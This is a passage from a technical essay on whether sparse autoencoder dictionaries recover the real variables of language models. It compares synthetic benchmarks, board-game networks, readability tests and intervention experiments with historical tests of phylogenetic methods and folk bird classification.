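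Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Probing scores correlated with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones, at between 0.48 and 0.87. For targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting, the correlation was −0.03. In spurious correlation removal, a dictionary built from the correct features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the last two tests.

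Even the better tests did not reliably distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three training seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures differed between the variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or causal editing against the known features, because both tests need concepts that people can put into words. The soft-frozen dictionaries' scores came closest to those of the trained ones on these same two tests.

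## How well the methods recover categories known in advance

A null model shows what a method does when the data have no structure to find. The opposite test compares the method's answer with the recorded true structure of the data. Systematists lacked such a test for years. Sokal (1983), in *A Phylogenetic Analysis of the Caminalcules. I. The Data Base*, complained that cladists and pheneticists were comparing their classifications with family trees that were only estimates.

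### Animals drawn on stencils

Joseph Camin, Sokal's partner on the early parsimony program, invented a group of animals to supply the missing record. He drew each new species by tracing its ancestor and changing a few details, so the features he left unchanged were inherited. He made 77 Caminalcules, 29 living and 48 fossil, with a family tree that covers 19 periods of change. Camin gave Sokal the tree in 1970. By then, two other researchers had drawn up the first table of characters, and later corrections to the table hardly changed the groups.

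Sokal used UPGMA to group the living species by overall similarity across 85 characters and found five clusters, or "genera". All five matched branches of the true tree, but the method did not show that some branches were much older than others. A sparse dictionary has a similar limitation, since it can list "pet" and "Siamese cat" side by side as if they were categories of the same rank.

The Caminalcules represent a single invented evolutionary history, and Camin never wrote down the rules he followed. Sokal therefore compared them with 19 published data sets, mostly to see how often the same trait had evolved twice or reversed, and found them within the range of real organisms. They were also not an independent test of Camin and Sokal's parsimony program, which had grown out of work with these drawings.

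### Viruses with a planned family tree

In 1992, David Hillis, James Bull and colleagues created a known evolutionary history with real organisms by growing T7, a virus that infects bacteria, in a chemical that causes mutations and splitting the population at planned points. All five methods they tried recovered the branching order, including UPGMA, which assumes equal rates of change. But the planned tree was completely symmetric, which suits that assumption. Because all five methods succeeded, the test also gives no reason to prefer one of them.

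In *Exploring tree-building methods and distinct molecular data* (2008), Sousa, Zé-Zé and colleagues grew the same virus along a less symmetric tree with branches of unequal length. After every five rounds of growth, they picked one spot of virus at random and continued from it. To make a lineage branch, they used one spot to start two separate cultures. They ended with 14 lineages and sequenced about 12% of each genome.

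The table gives the Robinson–Foulds distance between the true tree and the tree each method built from all the sequences, where 0 is perfect and 22 is the maximum. Neighbor joining is a distance method that doesn't assume a constant rate of evolution. A sequence signature lists how often each six-letter stretch of DNA occurs.

| Method | Distance from the true tree |
|---|---|
| UPGMA | 0 |
| Maximum likelihood with a constant rate | 0 |
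| Neighbor joining on sequence signatures | 0 |
| Maximum likelihood without a constant rate | 4 |
| Parsimony | 4 |
| Neighbor joining on ordinary distances | 4 |

Only methods that assumed a constant rate or used sequence signatures found the true tree. UPGMA was one of them, even though a statistical test on the same sequences rejected its assumption of a constant rate (p < 0.01).

Sousa and colleagues suggest that restarting so often from a single spot weakened natural selection and made the rate steadier than usual. UPGMA can also tolerate some differences in rate, as in the example with lineages A, B and C. The chemical caused mainly two kinds of mutation, which may have changed the six-letter frequencies in a way that helped the signatures. Neither advantage necessarily applies to gulls or frogs.

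The ranking also changed with other data from the same viruses. When Sousa and colleagues analyzed each gene separately, likelihood and parsimony did best, while UPGMA and neighbor joining did worst. They also mapped where various enzymes cut the DNA. When data from one troublesome enzyme were left out, most of the distance methods found the true tree from these sites, but parsimony and likelihood misplaced a lineage.

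Sousa and colleagues then checked whether a simulation could have predicted their results. They generated 100 artificial data sets from the true tree, using mutation rates estimated from the real viruses. UPGMA found the true tree in 4% of them, parsimony in 30%, neighbor joining in 43% and likelihood in 54%. Someone who relied on the simulation would have rejected UPGMA, the only one of the four that got the real tree right. The other three also misplaced a branch in the real data that they had never misplaced in the simulation, so the viruses must have differed from the simulation in some way that affected these methods.

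### Activations made from known directions

Researchers can test SAEs in a similar way on artificial activations. When Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 equally common directions, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three encoders found almost none. They attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active units, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The limit also suited the data, because TopK used exactly 20 units for every activation and the true number was usually within about five of that, though real text may be less regular.

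Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version with uneven feature frequencies, which is more like language. The most common feature was active in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about three in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, slightly more than most of them had before. But TopK now recovered only 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones.

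These percentages give very rare features the same weight as common ones. In this design, the most common 43% of features account for about 99% of all feature activity, and the most common 8% for about 55%. If each SAE found the most common features, TopK missed very little of this activity, but the other three missed nearly half. The SAEs' explained variance did not reflect this difference.

Korznikov and colleagues made the features independent of one another and argue that realistic correlations would only make the test harder. That is probably true, but interference between features makes their test harder than a real network. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, reading off an inactive direction gives a typical error of √(20/100), or about 0.45 of a feature's strength. At that level, about 40 inactive features would look as strong as a typical active one. If Gemma's features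 pointed in random directions and 160 were active in its 2,304 dimensions, the typical error would be only about 0.26. So a method that fails their test could still work on Gemma.

### A larger artificial benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a child can be active only when its parent is, just as something can be a dog only if it is an animal. The SAEs have 4,096 units, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer units than the model has features.

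Each SAE unit was matched to the feature with the closest direction, and an F1 score measured how well their activity coincided. The best SAEs, which used Matryoshka training, reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not fully separate. When more units were allowed to be active, the SAEs missed fewer occurrences of a feature but produced more false positives.

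Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance of the five encoders but recovered features poorly. It chooses the unit that best fits the activation, subtracts that unit's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions got better while its recovery of the features got worse. They think it exploits accidental overlaps between directions. Realists who hope that stronger encoders will bring SAEs closer to the uniqueness theorems need to account for this result.

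Another result is more encouraging for realists. When the features varied more in strength, every SAE learned more accurate directions, but its units detected weak occurrences less reliably. Peng and colleagues' theory also requires features to vary in strength.

However, the benchmark does not rank encoders consistently. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on it and measured the average similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one. With 20 active units, TopK scored highest, at 0.64, and Matryoshka lowest, at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best, though they did not test plain TopK. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, Matryoshka beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU in one study and lost to both in the other, so a result for Matryoshka SAEs may hold only for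 one way of training them.

The best number of active units (L0) is also uncertain. In their earlier tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting L0 too low damaged every unit, while setting it too high left many of them correct. But in the experiment by Chen and colleagues that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, recovery collapsed when the limit on active units rose from 20 to 50. Whether it is better to err on the high side may therefore depend on the encoder and the data.

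Even an SAE with a perfect score could lack units for some human concepts. Chanin used this same artificial model to check the standard SAE tests, and defined some of the target categories as combinations of features. For instance, the concept "the letter L" might correspond to one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase letter. An SAE could then learn both features correctly but have no single unit for the concept.

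### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers can use artificial activations to test whether an SAE finds the directions that generated the data. To test whether it finds a model's variables, they need a complete network whose workings they know, because artificial activations don't feed into later layers.

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that takes a short program in RASP, a language designed around the operations of a transformer, and calculates transformer weights that carry it out. The programmer knows every variable because the program names it. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used four of these networks, including one that reverses a list and one that sorts a list, to test an SAE-based method for finding the parts of attention that carry out the computation. The method separated these parts from the idle ones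 perfectly in all four networks.

A perfect score here is weak evidence, like the five correct trees from the symmetric virus history, because the test was easy. The inputs had at most six tokens, and each compiled network did only one job. Compiled networks also give each variable its own coordinates, at right angles to the others, so there is no superposition to undo. *Tracr* recommends treating such tests as a minimum requirement and warns that a method could succeed by exploiting this layout.

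*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two larger, less tidy collections from 2024, one with 121 programs written by GPT-4 and the other with 86 programs. For the second, the developers trained ordinary-looking networks to respond to internal changes as the programs would. For example, replacing a network's value for "length of the list" should change its output as it would change the program's. This comes close to the definition of a model variable, so the collection would be a good test of whether an SAE merges "red" and "square" when the network uses them separately. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the collection isn't directly applicable to SAEs, and their own benchmark has no network to experiment on.

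### Networks that learned a board game

A network trained on a board game learns by ordinary training, but the researcher knows the state of the board. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small transformers, one for chess and one for Othello. Both transformers received only lists of moves and had to infer the position from them.

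Two measures show how well the units capture facts about the board. Coverage is the average F1 score across facts such as "there is a knight on f3", using the single unit that best predicts each fact. Board reconstruction measures how much of the board can be filled in correctly by combining all the units that are right about some fact at least 95% of the time.

| Best result | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
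|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear classifiers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs of the trained networks kept most of the information about the board but seldom had one unit per fact. A unit that is active only when there is a knight on f3, but in only a third of those positions, gets an F1 of 0.5. Several such units can together identify all the positions with a knight on f3. A critic would say that the SAE split up a single variable. A realist could answer that the network itself represents common arrangements of pieces, and that single squares are the researchers' categories. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on such preconceptions.

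The Othello network shows how easily researchers can test for the wrong categories. Li and colleagues, who trained it, could read the board only with a nonlinear classifier. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear classifiers were enough if they were trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. Karvonen and colleagues' SAE units also tended to distinguish "mine" from "theirs". Someone who had scored a dictionary on black and white would have blamed the SAE when the mistake was in the choice of categories.

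With the corrected list, the squares are good candidates for model variables, because editing the network's record of the board can change its next move. The low coverage is therefore evidence against the claim that SAEs find such variables. But Othello is an unfavorable case for a sparse method. Every square is always empty, mine or theirs, so the network has to track 64 facts at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that in some layers of an Othello network, the number of active units was almost as high as the number of dimensions in the activation, 128. The uniqueness theorems require at least twice as many dimensions as active units, so they don't apply to those layers.

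Results also vary widely between encoders. In an early report, Huben and colleagues (2024) found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello network. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight types of SAE on Li and colleagues' network, each with 8,192 units and roughly 180 to 260 active. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Five of the SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues' release, and the three new ones had differently scaled inputs, so the type of encoder may not explain the whole range. Even so, dictionaries with similar sparsity gave very different impressions of how much board information the network contained.

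A linear classifier identified the state of the squares with 99.4% accuracy at the same layer. But Cao and colleagues note that high accuracy doesn't guarantee an orderly model of the game. They cite Vafa and colleagues, who studied an Othello network trained on championship games. That network would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. For that network, board states may be the wrong categories to test for, even though they describe the game exactly.

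### When the data are built to fit the method

Every artificial activation in these tests is the sum of a few directions from a long list. An SAE that recovers the list works on the kind of data it was designed for, but nobody knows whether a language model's activations have the same structure. Testing UPGMA, a method for building evolutionary trees that assumes all lineages change at one rate, on simulated lineages that meet that assumption would have the same weakness.

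Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and treat their benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that if an SAE fails when the superposition picture is true by construction, it is unlikely to work on a real network. They conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and not in the hypothesis about how networks represent things. Every SAE they tested fell short, which is good evidence of a problem with the SAEs, but this doesn't rule out that the hypothesis is wrong as well.

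The lower-bound argument also assumes that the artificial problem is easier than the real one in every way that matters. UPGMA's record with the viruses gives reason to doubt this kind of assumption. It failed in 96 of 100 simulations based on the true tree but succeeded on the real sequences. That success could have been luck, since UPGMA succeeded in four of the simulations, but the same simulations also failed to predict an error that three other methods made on the real data. The SAE failures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report therefore make failure on a real network likely, but not certain. They are still a good reason to distrust current SAEs, particularly since the same SAEs also lag behind simple classifiers on language models.

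The benchmark's resemblance to real networks could provide some support for the superposition picture itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several patterns that appear in both their benchmark and language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well but reconstruct activations poorly in both. Sokal made a similar comparison between the Caminalcules and real organisms. The evidence is limited because the benchmark's designers included correlation and hierarchy after earlier work had shown that both cause trouble for SAEs. They also concede that nobody knows how many features a real network has or how strongly those features are correlated.

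A better test would compare the superposition hypothesis with alternatives. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building artificial data under other hypotheses, for example with features that lie on curved surfaces, and checking which kind of data makes SAEs behave most as they do on language models. If the curved data matched better, that would be evidence against superposition, which no score on the present benchmark can provide.

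## What human readability shows

People usually trust a dictionary because they can name its units. Readability may be a sign of accuracy if the training rule produced it without any help from a reader. But if people kept adjusting the method until the units made sense to them, the units would make sense even if the network used quite different ones.

### A classification chosen to match the eye

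Camin originally drew the Caminalcules for a study of how taxonomists make judgments. For that study, 22 people sorted the living species by eye and produced 49 classifications. Sokal and Rohlf also grouped the species by calculation, and the groups depended on whether they measured similarity by distance or by correlation.

Suppose three animals have these lengths for neck, body and legs: P (1, 2, 3), Q (2, 4, 6) and R (2, 2, 1). Q has the same shape as P but is twice the size. A distance measure groups P with R, because the distance between them is 2.2 and the distance from P to Q is 3.7. A correlation measure groups P with Q, because their correlation is 1 and the correlation between P and R is −0.87.

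Taxonomists also tend to classify by shape more than size, and the correlation classification agreed better with their groups. Sokal gave this as a reason for making it the standard phenetic classification of the Caminalcules in 1983. Its tree also reproduced the table of similarities better than any earlier tree.

This was a sensible way to choose a measure, but agreement with taxonomists could then no longer confirm the result. If someone tries ten measures and keeps the one that best matches taxonomists' judgment, it will match fairly well even if that judgment is a poor guide to descent. The animals' true family tree was a better check because the case for correlation didn't rest on it. The classification passed that check, so taxonomists' judgment had been a good guide to the descent of these particular animals.

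### Birds that different peoples name alike

People have also done well at telling real animals apart by eye. Ernst Mayr collected 137 species of birds in New Guinea and found that local people had 136 names for them. The only two species that shared a name were small green warblers. *A Brief History of Classifying Birds* describes a similar count that Jared Diamond published in 1966, with 110 local names for 120 species around one village. Ludwig's *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* reports that 85% of those 110 names corresponded exactly to scientific groups.

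Diamond took the match as evidence that species exist objectively. But zoologists and villagers might also divide up birds in the same way because they have the same kind of eyes and brains. Ludwig reports that the anthropologist Brent Berlin had students sort museum bird skins from the Amazon. Their groupings closely matched those of ornithologists and of two peoples in northern Peru, as we would expect under either explanation.

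The two explanations differ only where looks don't match descent. Diamond's villagers had separate names for the males and females of some species in which the sexes look different. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala class bats with birds. Ludwig argues that such a group can still be real, because bats and birds both have light bones, face similar predators and help spread seeds. So a name that doesn't follow descent may still reflect ecology, much as the pluralists would expect.

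Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, turned this difference into a test. They took the bird names of three unrelated languages and tried to predict which pairs of species shared a name. As predictors they used a 1974 checklist based mainly on visible traits and behavior, the 2023 edition of the same checklist, which reflects genetic research, and evolutionary trees. They also used body measurements, such as beak length, as a stand-in for how similar two birds look. The table shows how well each predictor did, on a scale (the Bayesian information criterion) where lower is better:

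| Predictor | Anindilyakwa (Australia) | Tlingit (Alaska) | Zapotec (Mexico) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 checklist | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| 2023 checklist | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| Evolutionary trees | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
| Body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
| 1974 checklist and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |

The evolutionary trees matched the folk names worst, though they should have matched best if the names simply followed descent. As zoologists learned more about descent, their groups matched the folk names less closely. An expanded version of *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* found the same pattern across seven languages.

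This is good evidence that shared perception explains part of the agreement, but it doesn't explain all of it, because at least 70% of the names in each language exactly matched a group in the checklists, including the 2023 edition. A checklist also has fixed levels such as genus and family, which may suit everyday names better than a continuous measure of evolutionary distance does.

### How readers influence a dictionary

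People's judgments of readability influence an SAE dictionary at several points, even though the SAE isn't trained on them. Someone who trains a dictionary and finds it full of unreadable units will often suspect a bad L0, the wrong size or a bug, and try again. SAEBench also includes an automated interpretability score, so a new encoder looks better if its units are easier to describe. Each of these decisions may be reasonable, but the dictionaries that remain have been filtered for readability, like Sokal's similarity measure.

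Readability also affects which units become well known, since people are more likely to publish a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge than one they can't describe. Sometimes it is part of the definition of a concept. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues define concepts in practice by their descriptions in ordinary language, so a unit without a description can't count as a concept.

The label adds another layer of interpretation, because a language model usually writes it from the examples that activate the unit most strongly. One label on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing units, links a unit to "factual statements or the act of verifying facts". But the evidence quoted with the label includes "factories" and a software package called "factoextra". The unit may simply respond to the letters "fact", and the labeler may have added the connection to factual statements.

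Language models then grade many of the labels, and on at least one task they are good substitutes for human readers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, found a rank correlation of 0.85 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores and people's scores for 56 units. Grading with a model is cheap, but it isn't independent of human categories, because the model learned those categories from human writing.

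In a natural language autoencoder, a recent method, one model describes a whole activation in text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation. A library's shelf mark is enough to find a book, but it may reveal little about the plot. The method always produces readable text, so readability isn't evidence that the description is accurate.

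### Labels that fit only some of the cases

Researchers knew before the current wave of SAE work that a readable pattern can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, could seem to encode one simple concept when they encoded something far more complex, and that mixtures of neurons produced the same illusion.

A neuron in BERT can seem simple partly because of the geometry of the model's activation space. If similar sentences lie close together there, the ones furthest along any direction will often be neighbors and have something in common. Common text datasets also cover only narrow slices of possible English, so a neuron can keep seeming simple until someone looks at another kind of text.

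Paulo and Belrose tested the readability of dictionary features without using labels, on dictionaries for a small language model. In each trial, a reader saw five passages, four of which activated a feature at about the same strength, and had to pick out the other one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The two researchers did the task themselves and were right 65% of the time overall, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They also scored well above chance for the weakest activations, so the features' readability wasn't confined to a few striking examples.

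A harder version of the test suggests that a unit's meaning can change with how strongly it activates. All five passages activated the unit, but one at a different strength from the rest. If the unit meant the same thing at every strength, the odd passage should have been impossible to identify except by guessing. When four passages came from the strongest activations and one from the weakest, a Llama model identified the weak one 51% of the time. Some of these units may represent a quantity that comes in degrees, such as temperature. But the model did no better than chance when most of the passages activated the unit weakly, which a simple scale wouldn't explain.

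Both tests begin with passages that activate the unit, so neither shows how often the unit is inactive when it should be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 examples that activated a unit, without a label for the unit, and had the model write ten similar passages. The unit's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

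In a dictionary of about a million units for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested units had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A unit labeled "watermelon" could therefore have a high interpretability score and still be inactive on most new sentences about watermelons.

Bad writing by the language model doesn't seem to explain the failures. Readers who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the unit as indistinguishable from the unit's own examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

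Only about 6% of the readable units had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, which is a fairly good result. But Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 units they had sampled, because a unit had to be common enough and still respond to shortened passages. The rarer or more complicated units may be less sensitive. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries.

Raising k in a TopK dictionary can make rare units less likely to stay active when a text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded texts without changing their meaning and checked which units remained active. On GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare units from 0.645 to 0.497. In the largest dictionaries, the same change reduced the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89.

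Many rare units barely make the top k, so a small change in wording can let another unit displace them. In one dictionary, the units closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it only 0.6% of the time. Dictionary size made little difference when k stayed the same, though the largest of these dictionaries had only 12,288 units. The result complicates Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's advice to use a higher L0, since a setting that separates features better might also make rare ones less reliable.

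A paraphrase can also change something that a unit accurately detects, such as a particular word. A unit that stops activating when a text is paraphrased is therefore an unreliable indicator of the topic in its label, but it may still track the wording well.

### Units that resist naming

In Paulo and Belrose's test, one unit in seven scored below 30%, close to chance. These units could be errors of the method or represent something people have no word for.

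Units that are active on a large share of tokens are hard to name from examples because the examples have so little in common. Many researchers suspected that these "dense" units were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the part of activation space that the dense units occupied and trained new SAEs on what was left. Few new dense units appeared, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the activations rather than in the training procedure.

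Sun and colleagues also found functions for many of the units that are hard to name. Some track a token's position in the text, and others help regulate how uncertain the model's next prediction is. A network needs these functions, but someone looking for topics in a list of passages could easily miss them. Discarding units because they are hard to name would therefore remove some that the model uses.

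Even a perfect dictionary could contain units with no everyday name. Suppose a network has to predict whether a writer will call the weather "pleasant" or "unpleasant", and it has a unit near its output that gets stronger as the temperature rises. A unit this close to the output shifts the odds between two words in only one direction, and shifts them further as it gets stronger. But the odds of "pleasant" should rise as the weather gets warmer and fall when it gets too hot. A second unit could correct the first by lowering the odds of "pleasant" at high temperatures, and a reader who saw that second unit alone might not work out what it was for.

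Readability doesn't predict very well which units will be stable, either. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared units before and after adding an adjective to a noun. The units that dropped out tended only weakly to have lower interpretability scores.

### Would an accurate dictionary be readable?

Realists have a good reply to the charge that readers select the features they recognize. A language model learns to predict text written by people, who sort the world into categories such as foods, prices and cities. Learning similar categories would help the model predict that text, so many of its variables may well be human categories, and a dictionary that described them accurately would be readable for that reason.

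Even if readable units are likely when a dictionary reveals the network's own categories, they are evidence that it does only if they are less likely when it doesn't. In BERT, single neurons and combinations of neurons could both seem to encode a simple concept when they didn't, so this appearance was weak evidence. Dictionaries of untrained networks also contain many readable units. A label that correctly predicts a unit's activity on new texts, including texts that almost fit the label, is better evidence because fewer wrong units would pass that test. A unit could still pass, though, by tracking a pattern in human writing that the network never uses.

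If readability came from accuracy, more readable dictionaries might also be better for controlling a model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared readability with steering performance in 90 SAEs for three language models. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more readable of two dictionaries was also better at steering about 65% of the time. When the researchers selected only the units that most changed the model's next-token predictions when amplified, the relationship disappeared. This is some evidence against using readability as a guide to accuracy, but the study compared averages for whole dictionaries, and a unit can be accurate without being useful for steering.

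A more direct test would separate the network's categories from ours, as the bird study separated descent from appearance. The Othello networks are a small example. Their SAE units tended to follow "mine" and "theirs" instead of the more obvious black and white. Readers therefore can't have supplied every category, although this one was easy to name once someone had thought of it.

Researchers could go further with an invented language in which nouns belong to arbitrary classes. "Spoon", "river" and "Tuesday" might take one verb ending, while "fork", "lake" and "Monday" take another. A network that produces the right endings, even in new sentences, must represent the classes. An accurate dictionary should then have a unit for each class, even though the nouns in it would look unrelated to a reader.

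The researchers could train dictionaries with many settings and pick the one with the best readability score, without looking at the noun classes. If that dictionary had units for cutlery and days of the week but none for the noun classes, choosing by readability would have made them miss a category the network needed. If the most readable dictionary also recovered the classes most accurately, the realist's explanation would seem much more plausible.

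## Whether the network uses the feature

A person can agree with a unit's label even if the network doesn't use the unit. To test whether later layers respond to the unit, researchers can change the activation partway through a computation, let the rest of the network run, and compare the outputs.

### Three ways to change a unit

Let x be the activation, d the unit's direction and z its current value. There are three common experiments:

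- **Removing the unit** replaces x with x − zd. If the output changes, later layers were responding to something along d on that input. If it doesn't, they may ignore d, or another part of the network may carry the same information.
- **Setting its value** replaces x with x + (v − z)d, where the researcher chooses v. Steering works this way. It shows that the direction can produce a behavior, but perhaps only at values the network never reaches by itself.
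- **Swapping** gives the unit the value it had on a different input. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate the general method, called activation patching, with landmarks. A model processes "The Colosseum is in", but with part of its activation taken from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If it now answers "Paris", that part matters for recalling where landmarks are.

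Swapping is usually the most realistic of the three, because the new value is one that the network produced on a real input.

### Why an effect is weak evidence

Suppose a later layer reads food along the direction (1, 0), and each unit of food raises the score for the word "menu" by one point. A dictionary contains the direction d = (0.7, 0.714), which has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the food direction. Adding 1 unit of d raises the score by 0.7 points, and adding 1.43 units raises it by about 1 point, as much as one unit of food does. A researcher who tunes the strength, as people usually do when steering, would see no difference between the effects of d and food on the score. "Red square" has a similarity of 0.71 to "red", so it could be scaled to match the effect of "red" in the same way.

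The larger push also adds 1.43 × 0.714 = 1.02 units in the second direction. If no later layer uses that direction, the mistake has no visible effect. If the second direction represents price, the edit changes price slightly more than it changes food, but only someone who also measured price would notice.

Something similar happens in real models. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a perpendicular vector of comparable length to a steering vector barely changed how strongly the output showed the intended trait. When the two vectors are equally long, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the steering vector. The paper estimates that 86% to 94% of a random change falls in directions that don't affect the output. The rest changes the scores of many words in no consistent direction.

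Swapping can also mislead in a stranger way. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and only the second can affect later layers. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0). Swapping either number alone has no effect, since later layers don't use the first and the second is zero for both inputs.

Now swap along the diagonal, d = (0.71, 0.71). A's value along d is 0.71 and B's is −0.71, so the swap adds 1.41d to B:

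(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The second number has gone from 0 to 1, and the output changes. The network never used the researcher's direction to tell A and B apart, although the researcher seems to have found where it stores the difference. Makelov and colleagues call the second number's route to the output a dormant pathway.

They found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John then gave a bottle of milk to someone. It should name Mary, and it does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used an optimization method to find single directions that seemed to carry this information, then swapped their values between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They also repeated the swap with only the part of each direction that downstream weights can read:

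| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the correct name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. The MLP direction is suspicious because swapping it had a far larger effect than swapping the whole MLP activation, which slightly increased the correct name's advantage. Removing the part of the direction that downstream weights map to zero also eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect under the same test, and other experiments supported it.

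SAE training doesn't search for directions that change the output, so an SAE unit's effect is less likely to come through a dormant pathway than the effect of a direction found by such a search. But trying thousands of units and reporting the one with the largest effect brings back some of that risk.

### Does the network favor dictionary directions?

A stricter test is whether the network responds more sharply to a unit's direction than to other directions. Under superposition, it should in theory do so, because every active feature produces small stray readings along the others. A network that computes with these features has to suppress small readings and pass on large ones, so it should respond more to a change along one feature than to an equally large change spread over several.

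Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this as follows:

1. Take an activation at an early layer and rotate it toward a chosen direction, keeping its length the same.
2. Find the angle at which the activation near the end of the network has changed by a set amount. Small rotations have very little effect.
3. Repeat this for a second direction and for mixtures of the two.

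They then fitted an exponent p to the results:

(a/a₁)ᵖ + (b/a₂)ᵖ = 1

Here a and b are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the threshold, and a₁ and a₂ are the amounts needed when each direction is used alone. If p is 2, the two directions have no special status relative to mixtures of them. If p is larger, mixtures need a larger perturbation than they would at p = 2. When the network is equally sensitive to both directions, an equal mixture needs a perturbation 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone, which is 1.05 times for p = 2.3 and 1.12 times for p = 3.

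| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Average p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE units | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

Differences between random activations are the most demanding control because they vary in the same ways as real activations but don't stand for any concept. Good controls have been hard to design. Daniel (2024) found that some of Heimersheim's earlier experiments on GPT-2 were flawed because their control directions involved subtracting the original activation.

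So the network treats SAE directions differently from principal components and random directions, although the effect is small. The test covered only the 33 most active units of one dictionary. Rarer units, which change more from seed to seed, might do worse.

A unit can also have a high exponent p without pointing exactly along one of the network's features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the test to a small artificial network with known features. The true feature directions had exponents between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them still had exponents between 2.3 and 2.6. The SAE result would therefore fit units that are only roughly aligned with the network's features.

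The test can also miss merged units. Suppose later layers respond separately to red, square, yellow and circle, each with the same sensitivity. Adding an amount a of "red square" and b of "yellow circle" gives a response that depends on

2(a/√2)ᵖ + 2(b/√2)ᵖ = 2^(1 − p/2) · (aᵖ + bᵖ)

Rescaling each direction by its own threshold removes the constant in front, so the fitted exponent is the same as it would be for "red" and "yellow", and the merged units pass just as easily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that an exponent p above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

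### Selective effects and unfamiliar text

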